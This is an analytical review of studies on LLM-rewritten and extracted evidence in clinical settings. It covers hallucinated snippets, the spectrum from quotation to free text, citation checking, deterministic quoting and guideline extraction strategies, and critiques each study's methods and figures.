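### Most of the "rewritten" snippets were quotations

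Of the 108 LLM snippets that clinicians rated, only 42 were abstractive, and the other 66 kept the report's wording. The paper therefore compares raw sentences with a mixture that was about 60% quotation. It does not give separate usefulness ratings for the abstractive and quoted snippets, so we can't tell whether the clinicians liked the new wording or the LLM's choice of what to copy.

The raw sentences also had disadvantages that have little to do with quoting itself. One was "Basal cell skin ca.", with no indication of when the patient had the cancer or whether a doctor had removed it. Another mentioned that the patient was waiting for a "biopsy", but not of what. A tool that quoted two or three neighboring sentences might have done better. The LLM could return several sentences at once. For one patient, it produced what looks like a long extract from a radiology report, about consolidation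 in the upper and lower lobes of the right lung.

The candidate pools also differed. The LLM had already discarded anything that did not answer a query about the three diagnoses or their risk factors. The raw pool held every kind of sentence in the recent record, and the additive model had to find the relevant ones without that filtering. The study therefore reduced the selection problem in Ahsan and colleagues' comparison but did not remove it.

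### Hallucinations that clinicians rated as useful

After the main ratings, a clinician compared the 42 abstractive snippets with their source reports and found five that were wholly or partly hallucinated. That is 12% of the abstractive snippets, or 5% of everything the LLM produced. With so few cases, the true rate for abstractive snippets could plausibly be between 5% and 25%.

| Snippet | What the clinician found in the report | Original rating |
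|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a bleeding colon lesion." | The patient used to have one but no longer does | Useful |
| "The patient has a history of heart failure." | The report mentions only a coronary bypass and seems to be cut off | Useful |
| "The patient had a brain tumor removed." | It was a pituitary adenoma, which clinicians don't usually call a brain tumor | Useful |
| "The patient has a mass in her breast." | The header mentions a mass, but the body of the report does not | Weakly correlated |
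| "The patient has a history of sepsis." | The report says "R/O", meaning that doctors wanted to rule sepsis out | Weakly correlated |

The colon lesion is a real example of the error in the invented ulcer note, because the LLM presented a past problem as a current one. A clinician looking for signs of cancer rated the evidence as useful. Almost anyone who had not checked the report would have done the same, since a "bleeding colon lesion" is the kind of finding the tool is meant to retrieve.

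Reading the charts a few minutes earlier did not help the clinicians recognize the hallucinations. For four of the five, they said they remembered seeing the evidence during their own review. McInerney and colleagues think the statements may have been true of the patient at another time, so a clinician could have seen something similar elsewhere in the chart. If so, a general memory of the chart is a poor check on a snippet and can even make a false one more convincing. The errors became clear only when the snippets were compared with the specific report.

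Clinicians rated three hallucinations as useful, all among the 20 useful snippets from the best-performing version of the tool. Counting them as not useful lowers that version's pooled share of useful snippets from 38% to 32% and its lead over raw sentences from about 15 points to 9. The ranking may favor some hallucinations, because a confident but false statement about a bleeding lesion should change the log odds of cancer more than an accurate statement that the lesion is gone.

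Models other than Flan-T5 make similar errors. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three newer but still small models rephrase hospital notes. In a sample of the output, the most common error was misreading the clinical context. The models also confused past with present, got measurements wrong and misread shorthand, sometimes taking a blood pressure for a breathing rate.

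### Seven changes of mind

At the end of each case, the clinicians could revise their estimates. They did so in seven of the 58 reviews:

| Version | Change | Evidence that prompted it | Diagnosis later recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, by confidence | Pneumonia: unlikely to somewhat likely | Consolidation in the right lung | Pneumonia |
| Rewritten, by confidence | Pulmonary edema: unlikely to somewhat likely | Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | Pulmonary edema |
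| Raw sentences | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | Basal cell skin cancer | Pulmonary edema |
| Raw sentences | Cancer: unlikely to somewhat likely | Waiting for a "biopsy" | Pulmonary edema |
| Raw sentences | Pneumonia: somewhat to very likely; pulmonary edema: somewhat likely to unlikely | Shadowing in the lower lungs | None of the three |
| Rewritten, by risk | Pneumonia: somewhat to very likely | X-ray report of pneumonia | None of the three |
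| Rewritten, by risk | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | History of chronic lymphocytic leukemia | None of the three |

Two of the changes were toward a diagnosis that appeared in the patient's later reports. Both came from the version ranked by confidence, which had the lowest usefulness ratings. McInerney and colleagues suggest that the tool might help clinicians catch more diagnoses but also cause more false alarms, and say that more data is needed. Seven cases are too few to show that any version changed minds more often or for better reasons than another.

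The other five changes weren't necessarily mistakes. Chronic lymphocytic leukemia is a cancer, so a clinician who learned of it was right to raise the estimate, regardless of what the later reports mentioned. This case supports the tool, because the clinician had just read the chart and missed the leukemia. All three versions, including the one that only quoted, found useful evidence that the clinicians did not remember from their own reading.

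Generated text can also influence a reader by stating a conclusion, as in the pulmonary edema case. The snippet had three sentences in the style of a heart-tracing report, followed by "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." The last sentence looks like the LLM's own answer, since the prompt had asked why the patient was at risk of pulmonary edema. The clinician then raised the estimate for that condition. The heart finding may have been the reason, but the snippet also supplied the conclusion, which a quotation from the tracing would have left to the clinician.

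The study had no comparison group that read the chart for a few more minutes without the tool, so some of the clinicians might have changed their minds after a second look anyway.

### What rewriting cost the risk model

The additive model predicted diagnoses less well from the LLM's rewritten snippets than from raw note sentences. Its AUC for distinguishing patients who later received a diagnosis from those who did not was 0.795 with raw sentences and 0.733 with snippets. It missed most later diagnoses with either input, flagging 20.5% with raw sentences and 15.0% with snippets.

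The additive structure itself reduced performance only slightly by this measure. Clinical Longformer, a conventional model that can process long texts, scored 0.796 on the full notes. However, it flagged more of the later diagnoses, at 28.8%.

Results were more favorable to rewriting in DistillNote, a 2025 framework that tests summaries by how well a model can predict from them. LLMs summarized about 65,000 hospital admission notes in three ways, and other LLMs then learned to predict from the notes or the summaries whether the patient had heart failure during that visit. The AUC was 0.94 with the original notes and 0.92 with the shortest summaries, which DistillNote describes as keeping 97% of the performance.

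It also describes those summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but by its own counts the notes averaged 412 words and the shortest summaries 87, a ratio of a little under five. The figure of 20 may come from a different calculation in the same paper, which divides the percentage of text removed (79.0%) by the percentage of AUC lost (4.0%, averaged over the models) to get 19.8.

"97%" is also generous, because a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 and would "keep" more than half of the performance. Measured from 0.5, DistillNote's shortest summaries lost about 5% of the original notes' advantage over guessing, and Flan-T5's snippets lost about 21%. Two other studies fall within or below that range:

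| Study | What the LLM wrote | What the model predicted | AUC with original text | AUC with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McInerney and colleagues | Snippets answering set queries | Cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary edema, before the diagnosis was certain | 0.795 | 0.733 |
| K and colleagues | Answers to 50 set questions | Death in hospital | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| DistillNote | Short general summary | Heart failure during the visit | 0.94 | 0.92 |
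| Zhan and colleagues | Summary under six headings | Death within 90 days of discharge | 0.858 | No detectable change |

The last row comes from *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an LLM on cancer patients' discharge summaries without training it for the task. The row for K and colleagues uses the largest model they tested.

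Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between DistillNote's summaries and Flan-T5's snippets. DistillNote's summarizers condensed a single note of about 400 words and were told to keep whatever mattered for diagnosis, treatment and risk. Flan-T5 processed about 26 reports per patient in the rated cases and wrote about a report only if it answered "Yes" to a query, so anything outside the list of queries was lost. DistillNote's question was also easier. An admission note includes the patient's medical history and medication, and may well mention heart failure outright, whereas McInerney and colleagues tried to exclude notes from after the diagnosis became certain because these would give the answer away. DistillNote also used newer and much stronger models at both stages.

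A rewrite can lose details and still give a good AUC on a broad question. Models that Liu and colleagues trained on rephrased notes predicted death in hospital and readmission about as well as models trained on the originals. But they did 4% to 10% worse at assigning billing codes, a task that requires choosing among about 8,000 specific diagnoses and procedures and was scored on both missed and wrong codes. In a small sample of notes longer than 2,000 words, one rephrasing model's versions kept only 31% of the original facts. Rephrasing the notes in pieces of about 150 words raised this to 79%, but more of the resulting statements were unsupported because the model no longer had the rest of the note as context.

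Rewritten evidence can be worse for a risk model and still better for a clinician, because the model can add up weak signals from hundreds of sentences, which are of no use to a clinician who reads three. In McInerney and colleagues' tests, the model's performance began to suffer only when they limited it to fewer than 20 snippets. A hospital could keep the better predictions by computing the risk from the full notes and showing the clinician rewritten snippets separately. But the risk would then not be based on those snippets, so the clinician could not use them to see how the software had arrived at it.

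## Five degrees of rewriting, from quotation to free text

McInerney and colleagues could not isolate the effect of new wording, because most of their "rewritten" snippets were quotations. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, divided rewriting into degrees and built most of their test answers from the same source quotes. Their study is less useful for clinical purposes because the raters were lay people and only one of the four question sets was medical.

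### What each degree allows

Each sentence $u$ in an answer can cite one or more quotes $Q$, which are read in their original context. $Q \Rightarrow u$ means that anyone who accepts the quotes must accept the sentence. $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ means that the reverse also holds, so the quotes and the sentence carry the same information.

| Degree | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | $u$ is a quote | A list of source excerpts |
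| Quoted | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and $u$ contains every quote in quotation marks | Exact quotes, joined by a few other words |
| Paraphrased | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | New wording, with nothing added, dropped or concluded |
| Entailed | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | Can also drop details and draw conclusions that follow from the quotes |
| Abstractive | $Q \Rightarrow$ the cited claims in $u$ | Can also make claims that have no source |

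Worledge and colleagues call only the last degree "abstractive", although paraphrased and entailed text is also abstractive in the wider sense. "Free text" is therefore a less confusing name for the last degree.

The good rewrite of the invented ulcer note is entailed, because it leaves out the hemoglobin result. Spelling out the note's abbreviations would be paraphrase. "Naproxen probably caused the ulcer" would be free text, even if it is sensible. The bad rewrite meets none of the conditions, because the note contradicts it.

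### A blood-sugar question, quoted and entailed

One of the medical questions was "How often should I check my blood sugar if I have diabetes?" The quoted answer joins nine quotes from WebMD, a consumer health website, and is 143 words long. The entailed answer has four sentences and 68 words.

| Topic | Quoted answer | Entailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checks | The reader may need them "throughout the day" and should test as often as the doctor advises | As often as the doctor recommends |
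| Method | Three sentences on the needle, the test strip and the handheld device | A finger prick and a blood glucose meter |
| Records | Write down the results to share with the doctor | The same, in fewer words |
| A1c test (average blood sugar over two to three months) | At least twice a year, or as often as the doctor recommends | At least twice a year |
| Continuous monitor (a sensor under the skin) | "If you choose this method", it checks every five minutes | Consider one for real-time tracking |

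The entailed answer is easier to read, and nothing in it is plainly false. But it drops "throughout the day", the closest thing in the quotes to a frequency for daily checks. It also turns an option ("if you choose this method") into a suggestion ("consider one"). Whether the suggestion follows from the option is debatable, so even in a published example it can be hard to tell entailed text from free text.

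### How the systems produced the answers

1. For two of the question sets, software collected the top 50 Google results, cut them into excerpts of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. The other two sets, including the medical one, came with excerpts known to contain the answer.
2. GPT-4 answered each question with word-for-word quotes from the excerpts. It did this ten times, and the researchers kept the answer with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks.
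3. GPT-4 revised the quoted answer in three ways, without seeing the excerpts again. One prompt asked it to reword the answer (paraphrased), another to make it more concise (entailed) and a third to improve it by adding information (free text).
4. For each sentence in the revisions, GPT-4 picked supporting quotes from those in the quoted answer.

The extractive version was a list of the excerpts that contained the quotes. All five versions therefore started from the same evidence, which removes most of the selection problem in the two earlier studies. However, the entailed answers were also shorter because of an instruction in the prompt, so their ratings reflect both shortening and rewriting.

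The names of the degrees describe what the prompts requested, but GPT-4 did not always comply. One "entailed" answer began with "Yes" and then explained that two places were not in the same country.

The study also included two systems that did not start from the shared quotes. In one, GPT-4 answered without any sources, and Google's Vertex service then searched for passages to support each sentence. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot, as of August and September 2024, with its feature for double-checking a response.

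### What the raters scored

The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, similar searches that began with "Explain to a third-grader", questions that require combining facts from several sources, and consumers' medical questions. The raters were 31 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a screening test and received individual feedback. Fourteen of them returned about a month later to check the citations of the two additional systems. Nobody checked citations for the same question twice, because familiarity with the sources would have made the second check faster.

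They used five measures:

- *Fluency* is a score from 1 to 3 for how smoothly the answer reads.
- *Perceived utility* is a score from 1 to 3 for whether the answer seems to address the question concisely and in a suitable style. Raters gave it before they saw any citations.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence. The measure comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which found an average precision of 74.5% in the search engines of the time.
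- *Citation coverage* is the share of sentences whose citations together support everything in them.
- *Time to verify* is how long a rater takes to decide whether a sentence is covered. To allow for slow and fast readers, the researchers divided each rater's times by that rater's average for quoted sentences.

Perfect precision does not guarantee full coverage. Suppose a summary of the invented note read "She bled while taking naproxen and aspirin" and cited only the line about naproxen. The citation would count as precise, but the claim about aspirin would have no cited support. Coverage is close to faithfulness, but even a true sentence fails on coverage if the software does not cite its source.

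### More useful, but slower to check

Fluency and perceived utility rose with the degree of rewriting, and coverage fell:

| System | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported | Sentences with citations that do not fully support them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 12% |
| Free text from the same quotes | 38 | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | 34 | 43% | 18% |
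| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 13% |

The percentages are calculated from counts in the paper's failure analysis. The remaining sentences had no citation. Readers can see at a glance that a citation is missing, but they have to open an inadequate one to find that it doesn't adequately support the sentence. Between the quoted and entailed answers, coverage fell by only five points, but the share of sentences with inadequate citations rose about fourfold.

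Worledge and colleagues summarize their results with three larger figures: perceived utility rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking took up to three times as long. All three involve GPT-4 + Vertex, which differed from the other versions both in how it found citations and in how freely it wrote. Among the versions built from the same quotes, coverage never fell below 76%.

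The 200% figure is also hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 3, utility can rise by 200% only if every answer in one group scores 1 and every answer in the other scores 3. The figure may come from a rescaled score. In any case, much of the improvement came from replacing raw excerpts with a quoted answer. In the samples the researchers examined, 69% to 81% of quoted answers already had the top score, depending on the question set, so further rewriting had little room to improve the scores.

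Checking a paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer than checking a quoted one, although the two should contain the same information. For a quotation, raters only had to check that it was not taken out of context. The researchers could tell them in the guidelines to trust that every quotation was exact, because software had matched the quotations to the sources. If a product showed quotation marks without such a check, readers would have less reason to trust them and would lose some of the time saved.

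GPT-4 + Vertex's sentences took longer to check partly because it attached an average of 3.14 citations to each cited sentence, compared with 1.19 in the quoted answers. But Gemini never attached more than one, and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any version built from the shared quotes. Unsupported sentences were not the only cause either, because checking time still rose with the degree of rewriting when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences.

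These times are for single sentences. Checking a whole entailed answer took about as long as checking a whole quoted answer, or longer, even though the entailed answer had about 40% fewer words. Quotation is therefore better for a reader who wants to confirm one statement, but for a reader who checks everything, the shorter length of an entailed answer may make up for the extra time each sentence takes to check. The whole-answer results are less certain because they include only answers with a citation for every sentence, which may be the easiest to check.

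### On medical questions, shortening helped and rewording did not

For the medical questions, paraphrasing did not raise perceived utility scores. Only the entailed answers, which could omit information and include inferences, scored higher.

The quoted answers' low scores suggest that the improvement came from shortening. Of 129 quoted medical answers, 25 scored below the maximum, and Worledge and colleagues judged 20 of those too long. Only two of the 25 gave the facts without the conclusion the reader wanted. Conclusions mattered much more for questions that combined several facts. For example, when the question was whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted and paraphrased answers gave each director's nationality but omitted the conclusion, "No".

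A paraphrase cannot fix an answer that is too long, because by definition it keeps all the information. The rating scale also favored short answers, since raters were to give the top score only to a "concise" response, which is what the entailed prompt had specified.

Shortening doesn't require rewriting, though. Three of the nine blood-sugar quotes (the two about daily checks and the one about how often to have an A1c test) answer the question in 51 words, fewer than the entailed answer. The study did not include a quoted answer trimmed this way, so it is unclear how much of the entailed version's advantage better-chosen quotes could match.

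The medical results also depend on having the right source. GPT-4 never declined to answer in the two sets that came with suitable excerpts. In the two that relied on Google searches, it declined to answer 44 of 300 questions, mostly because the search had not found an answer.

### Choosing quotes first or finding citations afterwards

The versions built from shared quotes had a citation precision of 95% to 100%. The researchers credit this to the software choosing its quotes before writing from them. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) had developed this approach. Its model selects passages, groups them into planned sentences and then writes each sentence from its group, so it has the citation before it writes the sentence.

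They compared it with a method that cites whole documents. With the short citations, raters needed 22 seconds instead of 47 to check a news summary, and 35 instead of 59 to check an answer to a question. The short citations fully supported more sentences than whole-document citations did in the answers (94% compared with 88%), but fewer in the summaries (80% compared with 89%). About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence or the next one. A link that opens the passage within its surrounding text would therefore help with many of these failures.

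Software that looks for citations after writing an answer tends to match words instead of meaning. Worledge and colleagues examined citations that raters had marked as imprecise and set aside those where they thought the rater was wrong. The remaining errors made up 0.2% of citations in the quoted answers and 2.3% in the entailed answers, compared with 18% for GPT-4 + Vertex and 11% for Gemini. For both GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini, most of the bad citations shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. Some sentences also need several sources, and finding the right combination is harder than finding one good match.

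This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when citations are added, because the paraphrased, entailed and free-text answers also received theirs after GPT-4 had written them. But GPT-4 based those answers on a short list of quotes and chose the citations from the same list. GPT-4 + Vertex wrote its answers without sources, so some of its claims may not have been in any page that the search returned. It probably matters most that the software writes from the passages it later cites.

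Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, later compared adding citations afterwards with citing while writing, and their results seem to favor adding them afterwards. Human checkers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. On one set of open questions, the more advanced methods that added citations afterwards cited 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for the more advanced methods that cited while writing. Saxena and colleagues call this second measure "coverage", which in the earlier study refers to the sentences supported. They used mostly a small model and did not test choosing quotes first, so the two studies do not conflict.

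A system that writes from sources can still produce text that is hard to trace to them if it summarizes in stages. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had one model condense source passages and another answer questions from the result, with citations. Citation precision was 0.86 against the condensed text but 0.12 against the original sources. When the first model selected sentences instead of rewriting them, precision against the sources was 0.49, about the same as without condensing (0.51). An automatic scorer produced these figures without human checks and may have missed real support, so 0.12 is not a reliable estimate of citation accuracy. The same problem could arise in a hospital if a new summary cited last week's summary instead of the notes.

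### Faster checks can miss more errors

Worledge and colleagues measured how long a check took, but not whether it helped readers catch errors in the answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an LLM had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against three retrieved passages, and the third against an LLM's explanation of the answer.

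| What participants could consult | Average time per judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% |
| LLM explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% |

The times are for correct judgments only. The last column is calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group was much worse at spotting wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept nearly every answer are right about nearly all the correct ones.

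The explanation was a harsh test of generated text because the prompt told the LLM to justify the answer, right or wrong. Still, the result shows that checking time is hard to interpret, since a fast check can mean that the evidence is clear or that the reader has accepted it without scrutiny. Passages were not always sufficient either. When the answer was a list or a summary, accuracy appeared highest with the full article, although its lead over the passages was not statistically significant.

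Many readers never check the references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) describes a user study in which rates of hovering over or clicking on references stayed below 25% for every chatbot, but satisfaction remained high. For readers who don't check, coverage matters more than time to verify, because they will believe whatever the answer contains.

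### From consumer questions to clinical notes

It is uncertain how well these results apply to clinicians. A physician may recognize terms faster than a lay rater and may notice an implausible claim without opening the source. Perceived utility is a particularly weak guide because it did not measure whether an answer was correct, and the raters often lacked the knowledge to judge.

The sources also differ, because WebMD writes for the public in complete sentences that are readable when quoted, while a clinical note such as "Rpt EGD 2022 healed" is hard for many readers to understand. Clinical notes may have more in common with the sources for the third-grader questions, which were also in the wrong style for the reader. For those questions, paraphrasing raised perceived utility, and unsuitable style accounted for 28 of the 39 low-scoring quoted answers that the researchers examined. The lack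 of benefit from paraphrasing WebMD is therefore weak evidence against paraphrasing clinical notes.

Worledge and colleagues nevertheless recommend extractive or quoted text for helping healthcare providers read patient histories, which they describe as already "in presentable form". They recommend paraphrased or entailed text for turning a conversation with a patient into a clinical note. Their preference for quotation in high-stakes work is reasonable given the checking times, but calling patient histories presentable is optimistic. They did not test either recommendation with clinicians.

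The models are also from 2024, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines how well current models support clinical claims with exact quotes. No study appears to have repeated the comparison of all five degrees with clinicians as raters. However, *Evidotes* (2026), which describes a tool that adds research findings and personal accounts to online health posts, includes a small check by a doctor. The doctor reviewed 50 claims that the tool had written from quoted sources and found that the quotes directly supported 43 (86%). This is close to the 85% coverage of the entailed answers, but it rests on one doctor's judgment of text for consumers.

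Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose showing readers the kind of rewriting behind each statement. An interface might mark one statement as a direct quote, another as a paraphrase and a third as a deduction that depends on an assumption, so that readers with little time could check the riskiest statements first. They have not yet tested whether people can apply these labels consistently or whether readers would find them useful.

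## Answering from guidelines by selecting text instead of writing it

Worledge and colleagues could tell their raters to trust the quotation marks because software had matched every quotation to its source. A stricter design makes that check unnecessary: the LLM only selects passages, and ordinary software displays the stored text, so the LLM cannot change the wording. This design suits clinical guidelines better than clinical notes, because editors have already made guidelines readable and their exact wording often matters, as with a dose or a reason not to give a drug.

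### The model picks a label and software supplies the words

In 2024, Yeung, who works for the medical device designer Invetech, described a version called *deterministic quoting*. It modifies the usual way of answering questions from documents, in which software retrieves relevant passages and an LLM writes an answer from them:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages of about a paragraph, with breaks where a reader would expect them.
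2. It gives each passage a unique label, such as the document title and section number.
3. When a user asks a question, it retrieves likely passages and gives them to the LLM with their labels.
4. The LLM writes a short answer in plain English and quotes the passages it relied on, each with its label.
5. Software discards the LLM's version of each quotation and keeps only the label. It looks the label up in the original collection and inserts the stored text. If no passage has that label, the LLM made it up and the quotation is invalid.
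6. The screen shows the stored text in a blue box with a link to the source. The LLM's own prose appears on a white background.

Labeling can be difficult because two documents may each have a "Section 1: Introduction", and a collection may contain several revisions of the same guideline. A label for an old revision would retrieve an exact quotation of outdated advice.

Yeung gives preliminary figures from the developer's own test, which used 60 questions, private data and ChatGPT 4. None of the text in the blue boxes was hallucinated, as the design guarantees. Hallucinations in the white text fell from 12% to 2%. The share of answers with relevant quotations or data rose from 90% to 92%, and the share that answered the question rose from 83% to 88%. If these are percentages of 60 answers, the changes are about six, one and three answers. The lookup does not change the white text, so the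 instruction to cite a passage for every claim may explain the fall in hallucinations. Yeung does not say who judged the answers.

The text in the blue box is guaranteed to match the source word for word, but Yeung acknowledges that the LLM can pick an irrelevant quotation. Willison (2024), a programmer, points out on his blog that it can also pick a misleading one.

In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) had the LLM write only a template, which software filled with sentences from a patient's notes. One of their example answers begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences, two about a ruptured aneurysm and the operation to repair it, and a third about the surgical wound healing well. The quotations are exact, but the template presents the healing wound as a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues warn that templates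 can introduce inaccuracies. Their answers also had a 75-word limit, and when the quotations exceeded it, an LLM rewrote them, so the exact wording was lost.

### Four ways to extract an answer

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, removed the LLM's prose from the answer altogether. A clinician types a question and gets back only guideline text. The LLM first picks the one guideline that best fits the question and then extracts the answer in one of four ways:

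| Strategy | What the LLM does | How much the prompt tells it to select |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copies out the relevant lines | The minimum that fully answers the question |
| Lines | Reads the guideline with numbered lines and returns only the numbers, and software displays those lines | The maximum, including any line it is unsure about |
| Junior doctor | Drafts an answer from memory, then copies out guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft | The maximum |
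| Safety | Copies out full sentences and labels each as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical | The smallest set that answers the question |

Only the Lines strategy guarantees exact wording. The other three rely on the LLM to copy accurately, and Ive and colleagues do not report how often it copied accurately.

Picking a single guideline could be a problem for the woman in the invented case, who has an irregular heartbeat and a history of ulcer bleeding. However, Ive and colleagues argue that acute questions on a hospital ward generally concern one main problem, and that guidelines typically have sections for patients who need different treatment. The system also does not read the patient's notes, so it could show the physician what the guideline says about past bleeding but not whether this patient has bled.

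The study used three sets of guidelines:

- **UCLH:** 96 questions about short acute care protocols from University College London Hospital, averaging 746 words. The researchers built the reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines.
- **Somerset:** 50 questions about guidelines from an English hospital trust, mostly on complications of cancer and its treatment, averaging 3,153 words. Clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words.
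- **NICE:** 500 questions about national guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, averaging 5,224 words. GPT-4o-mini generated the questions, and experts reviewed them.

### Clinicians' ratings on short guidelines

Three clinicians rated the Lines and Safety answers to the 96 UCLH questions. The answers came from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The clinicians compared each answer with the guideline and gave it one rating for relevance and one for completeness. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

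| Rating | Lines | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 67 (69.8%) | 82 (85.4%) |
| Relevant | 25 (26.0%) | 8 (8.3%) |
| Irrelevant | 4 (4.2%) | 6 (6.2%) |
| | | |
| Just right | 60 (62.5%) | 49 (51.0%) |
| Minor addition | 22 (22.9%) | 12 (12.5%) |
| Major addition | 6 (6.2%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| Minor omission | 8 (8.3%) | 18 (18.8%) |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 (16.7%) |

More of the Safety answers were very relevant, but one in six left out something major. In an example about treating pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), Safety omitted the cardiology follow-up and lansoprazole, a drug that protects the stomach. Such an answer contains no sign that a line is missing. Lines more often included too much. Asked where to refer a patient with pancreatitis, it gave the right contacts but added material on imaging and ongoing care.

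The name "Safety" is misleading because the printed prompt contains no instruction to include every warning. The prompt includes "safety-critical" as a label, but the LLM has to select the smallest set of sentences that answers the question.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in major omissions. Lines' lead in "just right" answers is less certain, because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +25 percentage points. Lines had no major omissions in 96 answers, but its true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The zero is also a little odd, because the clinicians rated four of the Lines answers irrelevant, and an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the reader needed. Each answer could have only one completeness rating, so one that contained both too much and too little may have counted as an addition.

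All three raters were authors of the paper, and only 12 of the questions went to all of them. They all agreed on relevance for three of those questions and on completeness for six, although most disagreements were between neighboring categories.

### Longer guidelines change the ranking

Ive and colleagues also compared the answers with the reference answers automatically. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the extracted answer. The table shows the average length and recall of the answers, using gpt-oss-120b for the first two sets and DeepSeek-V3 for NICE:

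| Strategy | UCLH | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 45 words, 83% | 41 words, 53% | 66 words, 86% |
| Lines | 109 words, 94% | 147 words, 57% | 223 words, 89% |
| Junior doctor | 118 words, 87% | 223 words, 64% | 147 words, 90% |
| Safety | 45 words, 80% | 35 words, 49% | 78 words, 86% |

Recall scores can be compared only within a column. The Somerset clinicians wrote their answers in their own words, so even a perfect extract would miss many of those words. Longer answers also tend to have higher recall because they contain more words.

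On the short UCLH protocols, Lines had the highest recall. On the Somerset guidelines, Junior doctor had the highest recall, and Lines was no longer clearly better than Copy. Junior doctor also found the most medical terms in the NICE test with all three models tested (95% to 97%), and its answers were shorter than those from Lines. Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft helps the LLM locate evidence in a long document. The LLM writes the draft from memory and may get it wrong, but the reader never sees it.

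Telling the LLM to include any line it is unsure about adds more reading time when there are more lines. With GPT-5-mini, Lines returned an average of 441 words for NICE questions whose reference answers averaged 28. At 250 words a minute, a clinician would need about a minute and a half longer to read that than the Copy answer. On the UCLH protocols, Lines takes only about 15 seconds longer to read than Copy, which is worthwhile if it prevents a major omission.

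A hospital could have software select the relevant sections of a guideline before the LLM reads them. When the researchers used this method to narrow the NICE guidelines to about 835 words, Lines found more medical terms than the other strategies, but all four found far fewer than they had in the full guidelines. With DeepSeek-V3, Lines found 73% of the terms, down from 91%, so the narrowing had probably discarded parts of the answers. The word-level results published for this test are identical to those for the full guidelines, apparently by mistake, so only the medical-term results are informative.

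### No strategy rewrote the guideline

*SafeLLM* presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting, but none of its four strategies gave the reader freely rewritten text. The study therefore ranks extraction methods but does not show that extraction is better than rewriting. As in Ahsan and colleagues' study, nobody rated the same passages in both quoted and reworded form.

The ranking of the extraction strategies is also hard to interpret, because the prompts differed in how much text they requested. On the UCLH questions, the two strategies told to select the maximum amount of text gave long answers with high recall, while the two told to select the minimum gave short answers with less irrelevant text. Line numbers may therefore have had little effect on the ranking. The paper describes the LLM in Lines as looking for a minimal set of lines, but the printed prompt requests the maximum.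 Testing Lines with the Copy prompt's instruction would have shown how much the line numbers contributed.

Copy had a higher F1 than Lines on all three sets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the extracted words that belong to the reference answer, and on the UCLH questions it was 0.77 for Copy and 0.63 for Lines. Ive and colleagues write in their summary that line selection outperformed direct copying, which is true of recall on the UCLH questions but not of F1. The clinicians did not rate Copy, so it is unknown whether its short answers had as many major omissions as Safety's.

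### Exact words can still mislead

Suppose a guideline on the blood thinner apixaban contained these lines, which are invented and simplified:

> 1. Do not start apixaban if:
> 2. the patient is bleeding, or
> 3. the platelet count is below 50.
> 4. Otherwise, start apixaban at 5 mg twice a day.
> 5. Halve the dose if two of the criteria in Table 3 apply.
> 6. Stop it 48 hours before major surgery.

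Software could display any of the lines exactly and still misinform the reader:

| Question | Lines shown | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| When should I start apixaban? | 2 and 3 | The lines have lost their "do not", so reasons to avoid the drug look like reasons to start it. |
| What dose should I give? | 4 | The exceptions and the lower dose are missing. |
| What dose should I give? | 4 and 5 | The reader cannot tell who needs the lower dose without Table 3. |
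| What dose should I give? | 6 | The line is irrelevant. |
| Which drugs should I stop before surgery? | A line about aspirin, then 6 | "It" appears to mean aspirin. |

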